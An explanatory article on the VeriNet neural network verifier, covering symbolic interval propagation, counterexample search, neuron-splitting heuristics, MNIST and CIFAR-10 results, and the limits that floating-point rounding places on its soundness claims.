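# VeriNet: verifying neural networks by symbolic interval propagation

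## What VeriNet checks and what its answers mean

VeriNet is a program for verifying neural networks. A user gives it a network, a range of allowed inputs and a requirement on the output, and the program tries to prove that the network meets the requirement for every input in the range. It also looks for a counterexample, an allowed input for which the network breaks the requirement. Engineers want such proofs before they put networks into cars, aircraft and other systems where one wrong output can kill people.

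Patrick Henriksen wrote the first version of VeriNet at Imperial College London, during a master's project supervised by Alessio Lomuscio. Henriksen (2019) describes it in his master's thesis, and a conference paper of the same title, Henriksen and Lomuscio's *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2020. VeriNet builds on Neurify, a verifier that Wang and colleagues published in 2018. Neurify bounds a network's outputs by symbolic interval propagation, which carries linear formulas in the input variables through the network layer by layer. VeriNet uses the same method, but Henriksen added a search for counterexamples and a new way of dividing hard questions into easier ones. He also extended the method to activation functions that Neurify could not handle.

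### Networks and the limits of testing

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction, from input to output. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, sums them, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the total z. VeriNet's guarantees are strongest for ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, and the network has one output per class. Its answer is the class with the largest output.

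ReLU also makes verification hard. Without activation functions, the whole network would be one linear formula, and a linear program (a problem with linear constraints and a linear objective, which standard solvers handle quickly) would be enough to verify it. With ReLU, each neuron either passes its input on or blocks it, so the number of possible combinations doubles with every neuron.

VeriNet mostly checks local robustness. A classifier is locally robust around an input if it gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of it. Many classifiers are not, because changes too small for a person to notice can alter their answer. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Testing can find them but cannot rule them out. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard image collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel may get one step brighter, get one step darker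 or stay the same, there are $3^{784}$ possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. A million tests would leave almost all of them untried, and a right answer on one image does not imply a right answer on a nearly identical one.

### The question in formal terms

Henriksen and Lomuscio build the question from three ingredients: a function $f$ that stands for the network, a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each input $x_i$, and a class $c$. Writing $f_c(x)$ for the output that belongs to class $c$, the network is safe if

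$$f_c(x) > f_t(x)$$

for every other class $t$ and every $x$ with $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$ for all $i$. A tie counts as a failure.

The limits usually come from a single image. The user picks a distance ε and lets each pixel vary independently by at most ε in either direction. VeriNet therefore can't check a change in brightness, which shifts all pixels by the same amount, separately from other changes. It can cover brightness only by proving robustness to every change of up to ε per pixel, which is a much stronger claim and may well be false. Neurify could check brightness changes alone, but Henriksen left this for future work.

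In most of his experiments, Henriksen set $c$ to the network's own answer on the unaltered image, whatever the true label was. A proof then establishes that this answer stays the same throughout the range. For example, if the network classifies a handwritten 4 as a 9, VeriNet may prove that it answers 9 for every image in the range.

Not every requirement has the form "class $c$ beats all others". A year later, Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT* (2021), widened the output condition to

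$$\bigwedge_i \bigvee_j \left(a_{ij} \cdot f(x) + b_{ij} < 0\right).$$

The condition is a conjunction of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is a disjunction of linear inequalities, at least one of which must hold. The $a_{ij}$ are weights on the outputs and the $b_{ij}$ are constants. Local robustness can be written in this form. For example, with three classes and $c = 1$, it has two clauses of one inequality each, $f_2(x) - f_1(x) < 0$ and $f_3(x) - f_1(x) < 0$.

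The example that the 2020 method could not accept comes from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. These networks score each manoeuvre and recommend the one with the lowest score. A typical safety requirement is that a given manoeuvre never has the lowest score in a given region of the input space. With five manoeuvres, the requirement for manoeuvre 1 is a single clause with four alternatives: $f_2(x) - f_1(x) < 0$, or $f_3(x) - f_1(x) < 0$, and so on up to $f_5$. A counterexample has to violate every inequality in some clause. For ACAS Xu, that means an input on which none of the other four scores is below the first. For robustness, a tie with one rival class is enough.

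### The four answers

VeriNet returns "safe" when it has proved that the requirement holds for the whole range. It returns "unsafe" with a counterexample, and it runs each candidate counterexample through the actual network before reporting it. Anyone can quickly check an "unsafe" answer by repeating that run, but there is no similarly quick check for a "safe" answer because it depends on the entire computation.

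The other two answers leave the question open. "Timeout" means that the program reached its time limit, which was one hour in the published experiments. "Underflow", which is rarer, means that the limited precision of the computer's numbers prevented a result. VeriNet splits a question into two branches, one where a neuron's input is negative and one where it is positive. Once it has split every ReLU neuron, nothing approximate should remain, so it returns "underflow" if it still has neither a proof nor a counterexample. Neurify also returned "underflow" for one MNIST image that VeriNet found to be unsafe, and Henriksen suspected that using 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would have avoided this.

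A verifier is sound if it answers "safe" only when the property holds, and complete if it settles every question in its class, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "timeout" would be sound. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that their algorithm is sound for all the networks it accepts. They also prove that it is complete for networks with only ReLU activations, where splitting every neuron removes all approximation. For networks with the smooth Sigmoid and Tanh functions, they claim only soundness.

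VeriNet can need a very long time to reach an answer. On an MNIST network with 1,024 ReLU neurons, Henriksen tested it on 49 images with ε = 15 (pixel values run from 0 to 255). It found 24 unsafe and none safe, and the other 25 were still undecided after an hour each.

### How far to trust "safe"

A proof covers only the stated range. Henriksen's results for a network of 48 neurons show how much the outcome depends on that range. With ε = 1, VeriNet proved 95 of 100 test images safe. With ε = 5 it proved 73 safe, and with ε = 15 it proved only 8 safe and found counterexamples for the other 92. A proof for one image also doesn't carry over to a different image, or to the same digit after a rotation that takes its pixels outside the limits.

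The soundness proof treats $f$ as a function on real numbers and assumes exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ comes out as $2^{24}$. If the true bound on an output lies just on the wrong side of zero, a small rounding error can move the computed bound to the right side, and the verifier then returns "safe" for a property that fails. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that VeriNet is not sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, but add that they were "not aware of cases from the literature" where this had been an issue in robustness verification.

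One known remedy is outward rounding, which widens every computed interval by the largest error that could have occurred. Henriksen thought it impractical. For a layer of 512 neurons with 784 inputs, he counted about 200 million multiplications and allowed an error of $10^{-8}$ for each. This widened the upper and lower bounds by around 2, enough to make many problems unsolvable. His estimate seems too high, because it applies the whole layer's error to each bound. A single neuron accounts for only about 400,000 of those multiplications, which gives a widening of 0.004 by the same method. However, errors do build up in later layers, and the fast matrix libraries that VeriNet relies on do not usually support outward rounding. VeriNet therefore offers it as an option only for the step that turns formulas into numerical bounds. The option does not cover the matrix multiplications, and Henriksen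 admits he has "little knowledge" of how rounding affects the method as a whole.

Henriksen compared VeriNet's verdicts with those of other verifiers in 1,350 tests against Neurify, 500 against Marabou and 600 against DeepPoly, and found no contradictions. This agreement is some evidence against gross errors, but weaker than the number of tests suggests. DeepPoly allows for rounding, but it never produces counterexamples, so it could not have exposed a false "safe". Neurify could have, but before any splitting it computes exactly the same bounds as VeriNet, so it may share VeriNet's mistakes. Henriksen also ran a simpler but more demanding test. He took images that VeriNet had found unsafe, switched off the search for counterexamples, and checked that VeriNet did not then report any of them as safe. This exposed several bugs early in development.

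*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented techniques that use rounding errors to find inputs that prove a verifier wrong, and demonstrated them on two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves something only about the exact network. Users run a floating-point copy, whose results depend on the precision and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Szász and his colleagues planted neurons in an MNIST network that compute sums like $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, so the neuron can act as a switch for hidden behaviour. With the switch on, the network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. Every verifier they tested, including DeepPoly, missed at least some of these hidden behaviours.

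They did not test VeriNet, and they deliberately built their networks to go wrong in this way, so the experiment does not measure how often an honestly trained network would do so. The logical point still applies to VeriNet because its theorems also concern the exact function $f$.

Verifiers can also give wrong answers without sabotage. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, reports a trial on nine questions with known answers from a public benchmark. They switched off the attacks that verifiers usually run first to find counterexamples, so that the tools had to rely on their proof methods. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, returned a false "safe" on two of the nine, in one case only when running on the CPU. The GPU version of another tool, PyRAT, also returned a false "safe" on two. α,β-CROWN had made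 no mistakes on the same benchmark with its attacks on and its competition settings.

Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding. The trial had only nine questions, they call the results preliminary, and VeriNet was again not included. The results do give some idea of how much time safe rounding takes. The CPU version of PyRAT, which rounds safely at every step, made no errors but finished only one of the nine questions within five minutes.

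Rounding can also make an "unsafe" answer doubtful when a counterexample lies almost exactly on the boundary. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, used to accept counterexamples that did not strictly violate the property but came within a small tolerance of doing so. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this tolerance effectively changes the property being checked. A property could hold as written but fail once relaxed, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right.

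Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the outputs. If these also meet the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that answered "safe". If they miss by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool that produced the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference run is itself a floating-point computation and a borderline case might come out differently on another machine.

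VeriNet did not compete in 2026. The stricter rule applies to counterexamples anyway, and the organisers still have nothing to rerun when a tool answers "safe". A false "safe" loses 150 points, while a correct answer earns 10. But the organisers generally learn that a "safe" is false only if another tool produces a valid counterexample to the same question, which is unlikely on some benchmarks. For one set of image classifiers, the proposers had removed the images on which a standard attack succeeded, and they warn that their benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

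## Bounding the outputs and searching for a counterexample

VeriNet first tries to answer a verification query without splitting any neurons. It bounds how far each wrong class's score could exceed the correct class's score, and uses an LP solver to check whether those bounds allow a counterexample. If they do, it searches for a real one near the point the solver returns.

### Lines in place of ReLUs

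VeriNet computes the bounds with error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP), which Henriksen and Lomuscio adopted from the latest version of Neurify. ESIP gives each neuron a formula that must stay linear in the inputs, so it replaces each ReLU with a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines, one below the function and one above.

Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. Only when $l < 0 < u$ does ESIP use the two lines

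$$r_l(z) = \frac{u}{u-l}\,z \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_u(z) = \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on $[l, u]$, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. The vertical gap between them is $-ul/(u-l)$. For $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper line is $z/2 + 1$, the lower line is $z/2$, and the gap is 1.

The lower line drops below zero, which a ReLU's output never does, but it leaves a smaller gap below the upper line than a flat line at zero would. ESIP records the gap as a single number, the largest distance between the two lines. With a flat lower line, that distance would be $u$, the height the upper line reaches at its right end. In the example, the gap would be 2 instead of 1.

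### One formula and a row of errors

ESIP sends each formula through the lower lines only and keeps the gaps as errors, one for each relaxed neuron. Write $q_k(x)$ for the formula of neuron $k$, and $E_{k,h}$ for the amount by which it would change if an earlier neuron $h$ had used its upper line instead. The input to neuron $k$ then lies between

$$q_k(x) + \sum_{h:\,E_{k,h}<0} E_{k,h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_k(x) + \sum_{h:\,E_{k,h}>0} E_{k,h}.$$

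The smallest value of the first expression over the allowed inputs gives $l$, and the largest value of the second gives $u$. To minimise a linear formula, ESIP sets every input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and every input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit, and it does the reverse to maximise one. ESIP then multiplies the formula and the old errors by the slope of the lower line, adds the neuron's own gap as a new error, and combines the neurons using the weights of the next layer. A negative weight turns a positive error into a negative one, which is why there are two sums.

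Keeping each neuron's error separate lets its effects along different paths partly cancel. In his thesis, Henriksen works through a network with one input between −1 and 1. The first neuron feeds two others, one with weight 1 and one with weight −1, and the output is their sum. The first neuron's error contributes 1/3 to the output along one path and −1/6 along the other, so its total effect is 1/6. ESIP bounds the output between −1/6 and 1, while the true range is 0 to 1.

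Neurify's original method kept a lower and an upper formula for each neuron. It could therefore treat the first neuron as being on its upper line along one path and on its lower line along the other, although the neuron can't be on both at once. Its bounds for the same network are −1/4 and 1. (Henriksen gives 5/4 for the upper bound, but one line of his calculation has the constant 1/2 instead of 1/4.) Plain interval arithmetic, which keeps only numbers, happens to give exactly 0 to 1 here. Henriksen reports that formulas usually give much tighter bounds on all but the smallest networks.

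The formulas take a lot of computation and memory. An ordinary run of the network takes about $N^2$ multiplications between two layers of $N$ neurons. ESIP takes about $N^2 M$ for a network with $M$ inputs, and more for the errors. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, ESIP needs hundreds of times as many multiplications as an ordinary run. Henriksen's largest network, a classifier of small colour photographs with about 55,000 neurons, needed several hundred megabytes for the formulas of its first layer alone.

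### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad f_t = 2h_1 + h_2, \quad f_c = 4.5.$$

The network is safe if $f_t - f_c$ is negative for every allowed input. Plain interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 2 for both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and therefore 6 for $f_t$, which is not enough to prove safety.

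ESIP does better. Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so both get the lines $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$. On the lower lines, $f_t$ becomes $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)/2 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The gap of $h_1$ counts twice because of its weight, and the gap of $h_2$ counts once, so the errors add up to 3. Therefore

$$f_t - f_c \le 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 3 - 4.5 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1.5.$$

This bound has a maximum of 0.5, at (1, 1). A negative maximum would have been a proof, but 0.5 is inconclusive.

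The network is safe. The largest value of $f_t$ is 4, at (1, 1), so the true difference is at most −0.5. The bound is too high by 1 at that point, and all the excess comes from $h_2$. The input to $h_2$ there is 0, where the upper line gives 1 but the ReLU gives 0. The input to $h_1$ is 2, where the upper line is exact.

In most networks $f_c$ also depends on the hidden neurons and has errors of its own. ESIP then subtracts the errors neuron by neuron before adding them up. If $f_c$ contained $h_1$ with weight 1, the error from $h_1$ would be 2 in $f_t$ and 1 in $f_c$, so it would add only 1 to the difference. Separate bounds on the two outputs would add the full 2. The network is safe if

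$$q_t(x) - q_c(x) + \sum_{h:\,E_{t,h} - E_{c,h} > 0} (E_{t,h} - E_{c,h}) < 0$$

for every wrong class $t$ and every allowed $x$. Lemma 1 in the ECAI paper of Henriksen and Lomuscio sums the negative differences instead, apparently a slip. The negative differences give a lower bound on $f_t - f_c$, and a lower bound below zero proves nothing. With $f_c = 3$, for example, the printed condition would hold, because $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 3$ is at most −1. Yet (1, 1) would be a counterexample, with $f_t = 4$. Henriksen's thesis adds the positive errors when it bounds a wrong class from above, so the mistake is probably only in the printed lemma.

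### The LP call

VeriNet calls Gurobi, a commercial solver, once for each wrong class $t$. It gives the solver the input limits and the constraint that the upper bound on $f_t - f_c$ be at least zero. If no input satisfies these constraints, the network cannot classify any input within the limits as $t$. If the solver rules out every wrong class, VeriNet returns "safe".

In the example, the requirement is $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1.5 \ge 0$. The allowed inputs that satisfy it form a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2/3, 1). The call has no objective to maximise, so the solver may return any point of the triangle. Suppose it returns (1, 1). VeriNet runs this candidate through the actual network and gets $f_t = 4$ and $f_c = 4.5$, so the counterexample is spurious.

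At this stage the solver adds little, since ESIP could maximise the bound directly. The solver becomes useful after a split, which adds further linear constraints on the inputs.

Henriksen also tried a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that covers all wrong classes. It ran somewhat faster than the separate calls combined. But the separate calls show which classes the solver has ruled out, so VeriNet can ignore them in all later branches. This made the whole program substantially faster.

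### Searching from the candidate

When a candidate counterexample turns out to be spurious, Neurify immediately starts splitting, whereas VeriNet first tries to turn the candidate into a real counterexample. The LP describes an approximation of the network, so a real counterexample may lie close by.

The search uses gradient descent on

$$L(x) = f_c(x) - f_t(x),$$

which is zero or negative exactly when class $t$ ties with or beats class $c$. Each step moves the inputs in the direction that lowers $L$. VeriNet then clips any input that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit and tests the result on the network. In the 2019 version it takes at most five steps for each class, using a standard variant of gradient descent called Adam, and stops early if $L$ hardly changes.

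In the example, $L$ is 0.5 at (1, 1). A descent step from there raises both inputs above 1, and clipping returns them to 1, so the candidate doesn't move. A search from (1, 0) would move towards (1, 1) and also fail. No starting point can work, because no counterexample exists. A failed search doesn't prove this, so VeriNet has to split a neuron.

### Results on MNIST

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify on three fully connected MNIST networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLU neurons. They used five values of ε from 1 to 15, with 50 or 100 images for each. Of the cases, 810 were safe, 453 were unsafe and 81 timed out in both tools. They excluded six more images on which Neurify ran past its time limit.

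VeriNet found every unsafe case in less than a second and needed to branch for only one of them. Neurify timed out on several. The total speed-up on unsafe cases was 4,068-fold, counting each of Neurify's timeouts as 3,600 seconds.

That number depends heavily on a few images. The thesis gives the times, though its counts differ slightly. VeriNet took 9.66 seconds in total for 454 unsafe cases. Neurify found 444 of these in 6,023 seconds, timed out on nine and returned "underflow" on one. The nine timeouts add 32,400 seconds and bring the ratio to 3,977. Without them, it would be about 620. The ratio could be higher than 3,977, since Neurify had not finished those nine cases when it timed out.

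The local search made a large difference. But the comparison was with a verifier that had no such search, and Henriksen did not test VeriNet against specialised attack programs. VeriNet found nearly all the counterexamples within five steps and without splitting, so an ordinary attack might have found most of them too.

VeriNet was about ten times faster than Neurify on most of the safe cases that required branching. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute this largely to how VeriNet chooses neurons to split. The search for counterexamples did not contribute, because it cannot speed up a proof. Neurify was faster on four hard images, and VeriNet timed out on three of them. The table gives Henriksen's total times for the two smaller networks, covering only images on which neither tool timed out.

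| Network | ε | VeriNet | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 neurons | 5 | 14 s | 168 s |
| 48 neurons | 10 | 21 s | 607 s |
| 48 neurons | 15 | 72 s | 1,978 s |
| 100 neurons | 5 | 243 s | 3,491 s |
| 100 neurons | 10 | 340 s | 5,097 s |
| 100 neurons | 15 | 2,606 s | 4,303 s |

In the last row, a single image took up 2,589 of VeriNet's 2,606 seconds. Neurify solved the same image in 1,066.

### Sigmoid and Tanh

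ESIP works for any activation function that has a linear relaxation. Sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Tanh has the same S shape but rises from −1 to 1. Both curves bend upwards for negative $z$ and downwards for positive $z$. Henriksen and Lomuscio call an upper line optimal if the area between it and the curve is as small as possible. The optimal line depends on $l$ and $u$.

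VeriNet first tries the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the curve. The chord is valid, and also optimal, if its slope is no greater than the slope of the curve at the right end, $u$. A steeper chord would dip below the curve just before $u$.

If the chord fails, the optimal line is a tangent, and the best candidate touches the curve at

$$z_t = \frac{u^2 - l^2}{2(u - l)} = \frac{l + u}{2},$$

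the midpoint of the range. The reason is simple geometry. The area under a straight line equals the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, and no valid line can be lower there than the curve itself. To check that this tangent is valid, it is enough to check that it lies on or above the curve at $l$.

For Sigmoid on [−1, 3], the chord is not a valid upper bound, because its slope is 0.171 and the curve's slope at 3 is only 0.045. The tangent at the midpoint, 1, is a valid upper bound, because at −1 the tangent is at 0.338 and the curve is at 0.269.

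If the midpoint tangent fails too, the optimal line is the leftmost valid tangent, which passes through the left end of the curve. There is no closed formula for the point where it touches, so VeriNet approximates it. It starts with $z_0 = u$, draws the chord from $l$ to $z_0$, takes as $z_1$ the positive point where the curve has the same slope as that chord, and repeats the step from $z_1$. Each tangent is valid and better than the last, so stopping early is safe, and VeriNet stops after at most two steps. For Sigmoid on [−3, 3], the first step gives 1.48 and the second 1.27, close to the exact value of 1.26. The lower lines follow by the same reasoning with the curve turned upside down.

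ESIP uses only the largest gap between the lines, so minimizing the area between them is not quite what it needs, as Henriksen points out. Parallel lines may work better. On [−1, 3], the lower line that minimizes the area is the chord, and the upper line that does so is 0.17 above it at the right end. An upper line parallel to the chord would be only 0.12 above it.

The optimal lines are still much better than the simple ones that an earlier verifier used. The simple ones are two parallel lines, one through each end of the curve, with the smaller of the two end slopes. On [−1, 3] they are 0.50 apart. Henriksen tried both kinds in VeriNet on a Sigmoid network, without branching. At the largest ε, 0.03 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, VeriNet proved 95 of 97 cases safe with the optimal lines and 23 with the simple ones. The time per case was almost the same.

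Henriksen and Lomuscio also compared VeriNet with DeepPoly on Sigmoid and Tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons. Even without branching, VeriNet proved more cases safe and took at most 0.28 seconds per case, while DeepPoly took more than 8. Part of VeriNet's lead may come from ignoring rounding errors, which DeepPoly allows for, but Henriksen could not tell how much. The test of the two kinds of lines is better evidence for the relaxations because it changed nothing else in the program.

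### Tighter bounds since 2020

In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, including Henriksen and Lomuscio, review several ways researchers have tightened these bounds. One is back-substitution, which starts at the output and replaces each layer's neurons with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs remain. VeriNet later adopted a form of it called reversed SIP (RSIP). Another is to optimise the slopes of the linear bounds, as α,β-CROWN does. Some verifiers also bound several neurons together.

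Only the last of these would help with the example network. It has a single layer of ReLUs, so back-substitution gives the same bound of 0.5. Better lower lines make no difference either, because the bound on $f_t$ depends only on the upper lines. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both be large. Their sum always equals one of 0, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_1$, so it is at most 2. Since $h_1$ is also at most 2, $f_t = h_1 + (h_1 + h_2)$ is at most 4. This is below 4.5, which proves the network safe without a split.

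Kouvaros and colleagues' new method computes the same bounds as ordinary back-substitution but can be faster. Partway through, it checks which ReLUs can no longer switch between passing and blocking and drops them from the rest of the calculation. On two image classifiers with 11.7 and 21.8 million parameters, this cut the running time by up to 39% for small input ranges but by little for large ones. On a smaller network, the method took up to 18% longer than ordinary back-substitution.

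Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, get tighter bounds by cutting the input range where a chosen ReLU's formula changes sign, so that more neurons become linear in each part. They compared their tool with ReluVal, Neurify's predecessor, which halves the range of one input at a time. On the ACAS Xu networks, their tool needed fewer parts in 94% of cases, sometimes a hundred times fewer. It was faster in only 12% of cases, because every cut requires calls to an LP solver.

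## Choosing which neuron to split

When the bounds don't prove the network safe and the search finds no counterexample, VeriNet splits a neuron and repeats the procedure in the negative and positive branches. This method is called branch and bound. The network is safe if VeriNet proves both branches safe, because every allowed input belongs to at least one of them. VeriNet stops if it finds a counterexample in either branch.

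### Why splitting settles every question

The split ReLU is linear in each branch, so its error disappears from both. Once VeriNet has split every neuron along a branch, the ESIP formulas are exact there, and the LP either proves the branch safe or returns a real counterexample. Henriksen and Lomuscio base their completeness proof on this argument. A network with $N$ neurons has at most $2^N$ fully split branches, so the program must finish.

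The smallest MNIST network in the paper's tests has 48 neurons and therefore up to $2^{48}$ branches, about 281 trillion. At a thousand branches per second, checking them all would take almost 9,000 years. In practice VeriNet checks far fewer, because neurons whose input range does not cross zero need no split, and once the bounds prove a branch safe, VeriNet does not split it further. How soon the bounds prove a branch safe depends on which neurons VeriNet splits first.

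Splitting a neuron in the first layer adds an exact constraint to the LP, such as $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. In deeper layers, a neuron's input carries errors from earlier relaxations, so the 2020 version adds a weaker constraint. The lower bound on the neuron's input must be at most zero in the negative branch, and the upper bound must be at least zero in the positive branch. VeriNet then recalculates the bounds only for the layers after the split.

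VeriNet splits a Sigmoid or Tanh neuron at the input where its output is halfway between its values at the two ends of the input range. For Sigmoid on [−1, 3], that input is 0.45. The curve bends less in each part, so the bounds improve. Some error always remains because the curve never becomes straight, however often VeriNet splits the neuron.

### The impact score

The 2020 version splits the neuron whose error does most to loosen the output bounds. Let $T$ be the set of wrong classes whose upper bound is still above the lower bound of the correct class $c$, and let $|T|$ be their number. The impact score of neuron $h$ is

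$$s(h) = |T|\,\bigl|\min(E_{c,h},\,0)\bigr| + \sum_{t \in T} \max(E_{t,h},\,0).$$

The first term measures how far the neuron's error pulls down the lower bound on $f_c$. It counts once for every class in $T$, because raising that bound helps rule out all of them. The second term measures how far the error pushes up the wrong classes' upper bounds. If three wrong classes remain, and a neuron has an error of −0.2 in $f_c$ and 0.1 in one of the three, its score is 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. ESIP has already calculated the errors, so computing the score takes almost no extra work.

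Neurify, described by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, instead ranks the relaxed neurons by gradient, meaning how strongly the output reacts to a change in the neuron's input. The gradient doesn't measure the size of the relaxation gap. A neuron with inputs between −0.01 and 5 has a gap of only 0.01, while one with inputs between −2 and 2 has a gap of 1. If both have the same influence on the output, the impact score ranks the second far higher, but the gradient does not.

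Henriksen and Lomuscio report that Neurify splits every neuron in one layer before starting on the next. The two accounts are compatible if Neurify uses the gradient to order neurons within a layer. An advantage of splitting layer by layer is that no errors remain in the earlier layers, so every split constraint is exact. But Neurify may have to split many first-layer neurons that hardly affect the answer, and each of those splits can double the remaining work.

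### The example network, split both ways

In the example network, $f_c$ is constant, so only the second term of the score matters. The errors of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 2 and 1, and VeriNet splits $h_1$ first.

In the negative branch $h_1 = 0$, and the bound on $f_t - f_c$ is at most −2.5, which proves the branch safe. In the positive branch $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, so

$$f_t - f_c \le 2(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 - 4.5 = 2.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 3.5.$$

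At (1, 1) this is still 0.5, so VeriNet has to split $h_2$ as well. The difference then becomes $3x_1 + x_2 - 4.5$ in one branch and $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 4.5$ in the other. Both are at most −0.5, which completes the proof with three final branches.

Splitting $h_2$ first would have needed only two branches. The bound is $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$ in the negative branch and $2x_1 - 2.5$ in the positive branch, and neither exceeds −0.5.

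The score goes wrong because a split changes the neuron's formula as well as removing its error. Splitting $h_1$ removes an error of 2, but in the positive branch the formula changes from $z/2$ to $z$. With the weight of 2, this adds 2 to the bound at (1, 1) and cancels the reduction. Splitting $h_2$ changes its formula in the same way, but its input is 0 at that point, so the change adds nothing and the bound falls by the full error of 1.

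### Convolutional networks in 2020

Henriksen and Lomuscio also tested VeriNet on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. The first was an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU neurons. They used 50 images for each ε. Each cell gives the number of safe, unsafe and undecided images.

| ε | VeriNet | Neurify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 / 1 / 0 | 49 / 1 / 0 |
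| 2 | 49 / 1 / 0 | 49 / 1 / 0 |
| 5 | 42 / 2 / 6 | 37 / 2 / 11 |
| 10 | 1 / 6 / 43 | 1 / 4 / 45 |
| 15 | 0 / 19 / 31 | 0 / 12 / 38 |

VeriNet proved more images safe than Neurify only at ε = 5, where it proved five more. Its other gains are counterexamples, which Henriksen and Lomuscio credit to the local search. The table is also a poor test of the impact score against Neurify's usual order, because on this network Neurify skipped the convolutional layers and started with the fully connected ones. This made Neurify incomplete, and it returned "underflow" for all the images it left undecided. Henriksen and Lomuscio had found a bug in Neurify that could give wrong results on convolutional networks, and they fixed it as best they could before the test.

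The second network had 56,384 ReLU neurons and classified CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs, with 85.56% accuracy. Neither Neurify nor Marabou could handle it. Henriksen and Lomuscio believed it was the largest network any complete method had verified at the time.

| ε | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
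| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

At these values of ε, VeriNet proved images safe only against changes of up to a fifth of one brightness step. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so the range around an image contains no other image that such a file could hold. The results show that the method could run on a network of this size, but they give little information about the network's robustness to changes in real image files.

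### DeepSplit: counting the effect on later neurons

In 2021 Henriksen and Lomuscio replaced the impact score with DeepSplit, which they merged into VeriNet for that year's VNN-COMP. They distinguish three effects of splitting a neuron. The direct effect is the removal of the neuron's own error, which the 2020 score already measured. The indirect effect is the further error removed when tighter bounds on later neurons allow tighter relaxations there. The propagation effect is the change in the formula that made the score misleading in the example network. DeepSplit ignores the propagation effect because it made little difference for ReLU networks in their experiments.

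The new score adds an estimate of the indirect effect to the direct score:

$$s(h) = s_{\text{dir}}(h) + \sum_{k} \alpha_{h,k}\, s(k).$$

The sum runs over all neurons $k$ in later hidden layers, and $\alpha_{h,k}$ estimates the fraction of $k$'s error that splitting $h$ would remove. If $h$ adds a positive error to the input of $k$, the estimate is that error divided by $k$'s upper bound. If the error is negative, it is divided by $k$'s lower bound instead. VeriNet uses the upper bound for positive errors because if that bound fell to zero, $k$ would always be off and would need no relaxation. Since each score depends on the scores of later neurons, VeriNet starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards.

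Suppose neuron A has a direct score of 0.3 and adds an error of 0.6 to the input of neuron B. B has an upper bound of 0.8 and a score of 0.5. The estimated fraction is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so A scores 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.675. VeriNet therefore splits A before B, even though A's direct score is lower than B's score.

The fraction is only a rough guide. If B's lower bound is −1, lowering its upper bound from 0.8 to 0.2 shrinks its gap from 0.44 to 0.17, a reduction of 62.5% rather than 75%. In the example network, DeepSplit would also split $h_1$ first, because both neurons are in the last hidden layer, where the new score has no indirect effect to count.

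#### Splitting inputs

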